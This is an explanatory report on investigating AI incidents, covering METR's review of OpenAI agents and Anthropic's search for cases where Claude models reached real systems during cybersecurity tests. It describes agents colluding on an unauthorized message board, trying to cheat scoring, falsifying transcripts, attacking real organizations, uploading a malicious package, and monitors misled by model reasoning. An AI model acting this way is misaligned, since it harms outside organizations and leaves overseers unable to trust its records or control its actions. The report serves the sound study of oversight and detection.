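It can be unclear whether an event belongs in an incident database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In one OECD database entry, automatically generated text classifies a major service outage as an AI incident, although the company denied that AI had caused it.

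### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators of a single incident can use much more detailed records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also had a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

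They established from these that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators also picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts had gaps. This method checks an agent's log against a separate record. It misses messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, although METR thinks there were few of these.

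At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) also contained falsified entries. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more careful ones. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which often openly described their plans to falsify the transcripts.

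AI agents did most of the reading, and METR says they were often unreliable. They missed some of the falsified entries, and one summarized an episode without making clear that the agent involved had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had lied.

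METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation, so METR didn't settle whether any of OpenAI's monitors had raised an alarm. Hugging Face noticed the attack from its side and cut off the agents' access on July 13. OpenAI later said its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The investigation didn't cover that period either.

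### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, after finding a fourth incident. In all four, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

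Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts:

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| August, on a set that the first search had missed | Not stated | A fourth incident, from January |
| Later, with much wider coverage | About 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four, and none as serious |

The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Its transcript showed that the model had tried to abandon the task eight times, which may have been a warning sign. An auditor would need to know how often models do this in harmless runs before using it as an alarm. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which removed it within an hour of publication, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its July search.

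The transcripts were good evidence of what the models had done, but much weaker evidence of why they had done it. In July, Anthropic wrote, based on the models' written reasoning, that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the behavior reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

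In one test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. This suggests that the information was in the record and that the model had failed to use it. Showing the copies outputs from a simulation as well would reveal how often they wrongly answer "real".

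Anthropic also replayed the transcripts of three of the incidents to see whether its monitors would have caught them. In one incident, an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm. A company could run such a monitor with and without the reasoning and review anything that either run flags.

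Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of the actions in the three incidents. Classifiers that look for cyberattacks would have stopped all three almost immediately, but they reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. A harmless run of the same test would probably trigger them too, so the first alarm has a likelihood ratio near 1 among such tests. Anthropic doesn't use either system in its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

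### Incidents that nobody found

Because the incidents that somebody found probably left clearer traces than the rest, they can't show how often records reveal incidents.

Suppose 100 serious incidents occur, of which 40 leave obvious traces and 60 leave faint ones. Investigators find 36 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. Obvious traces therefore appear in 92% of the incidents they find, but in only 40% of all incidents. A monitor that catches only incidents with obvious traces would also seem to catch 92% of incidents.

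The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Matias and Zhang note that other developers quickly found similar incidents after OpenAI's became known. The public databases also include only incidents that attracted attention. Chincholikar and Chawla warn that their design can't show how strongly this selection affects their results, or in which direction.

Anthropic's widest search is more reassuring than the first because it found all four known incidents again. But a search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents (at 95% confidence). The miss rate could be higher for unfamiliar kinds of incident, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The widest search's first stage checked transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and excluded about 472 million from Claude's review.

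Reading a random sample of the transcripts wouldn't settle the matter. If people read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could rule out a rate above about one incident per 1,000 transcripts, but that would still allow up to 472,000 incidents.

Anthropic would learn more from seeded cases. It could plant transcripts of simulated incidents among the real transcripts, including some in which an agent causes harm but no web address appears, and count how many of each kind the search finds.
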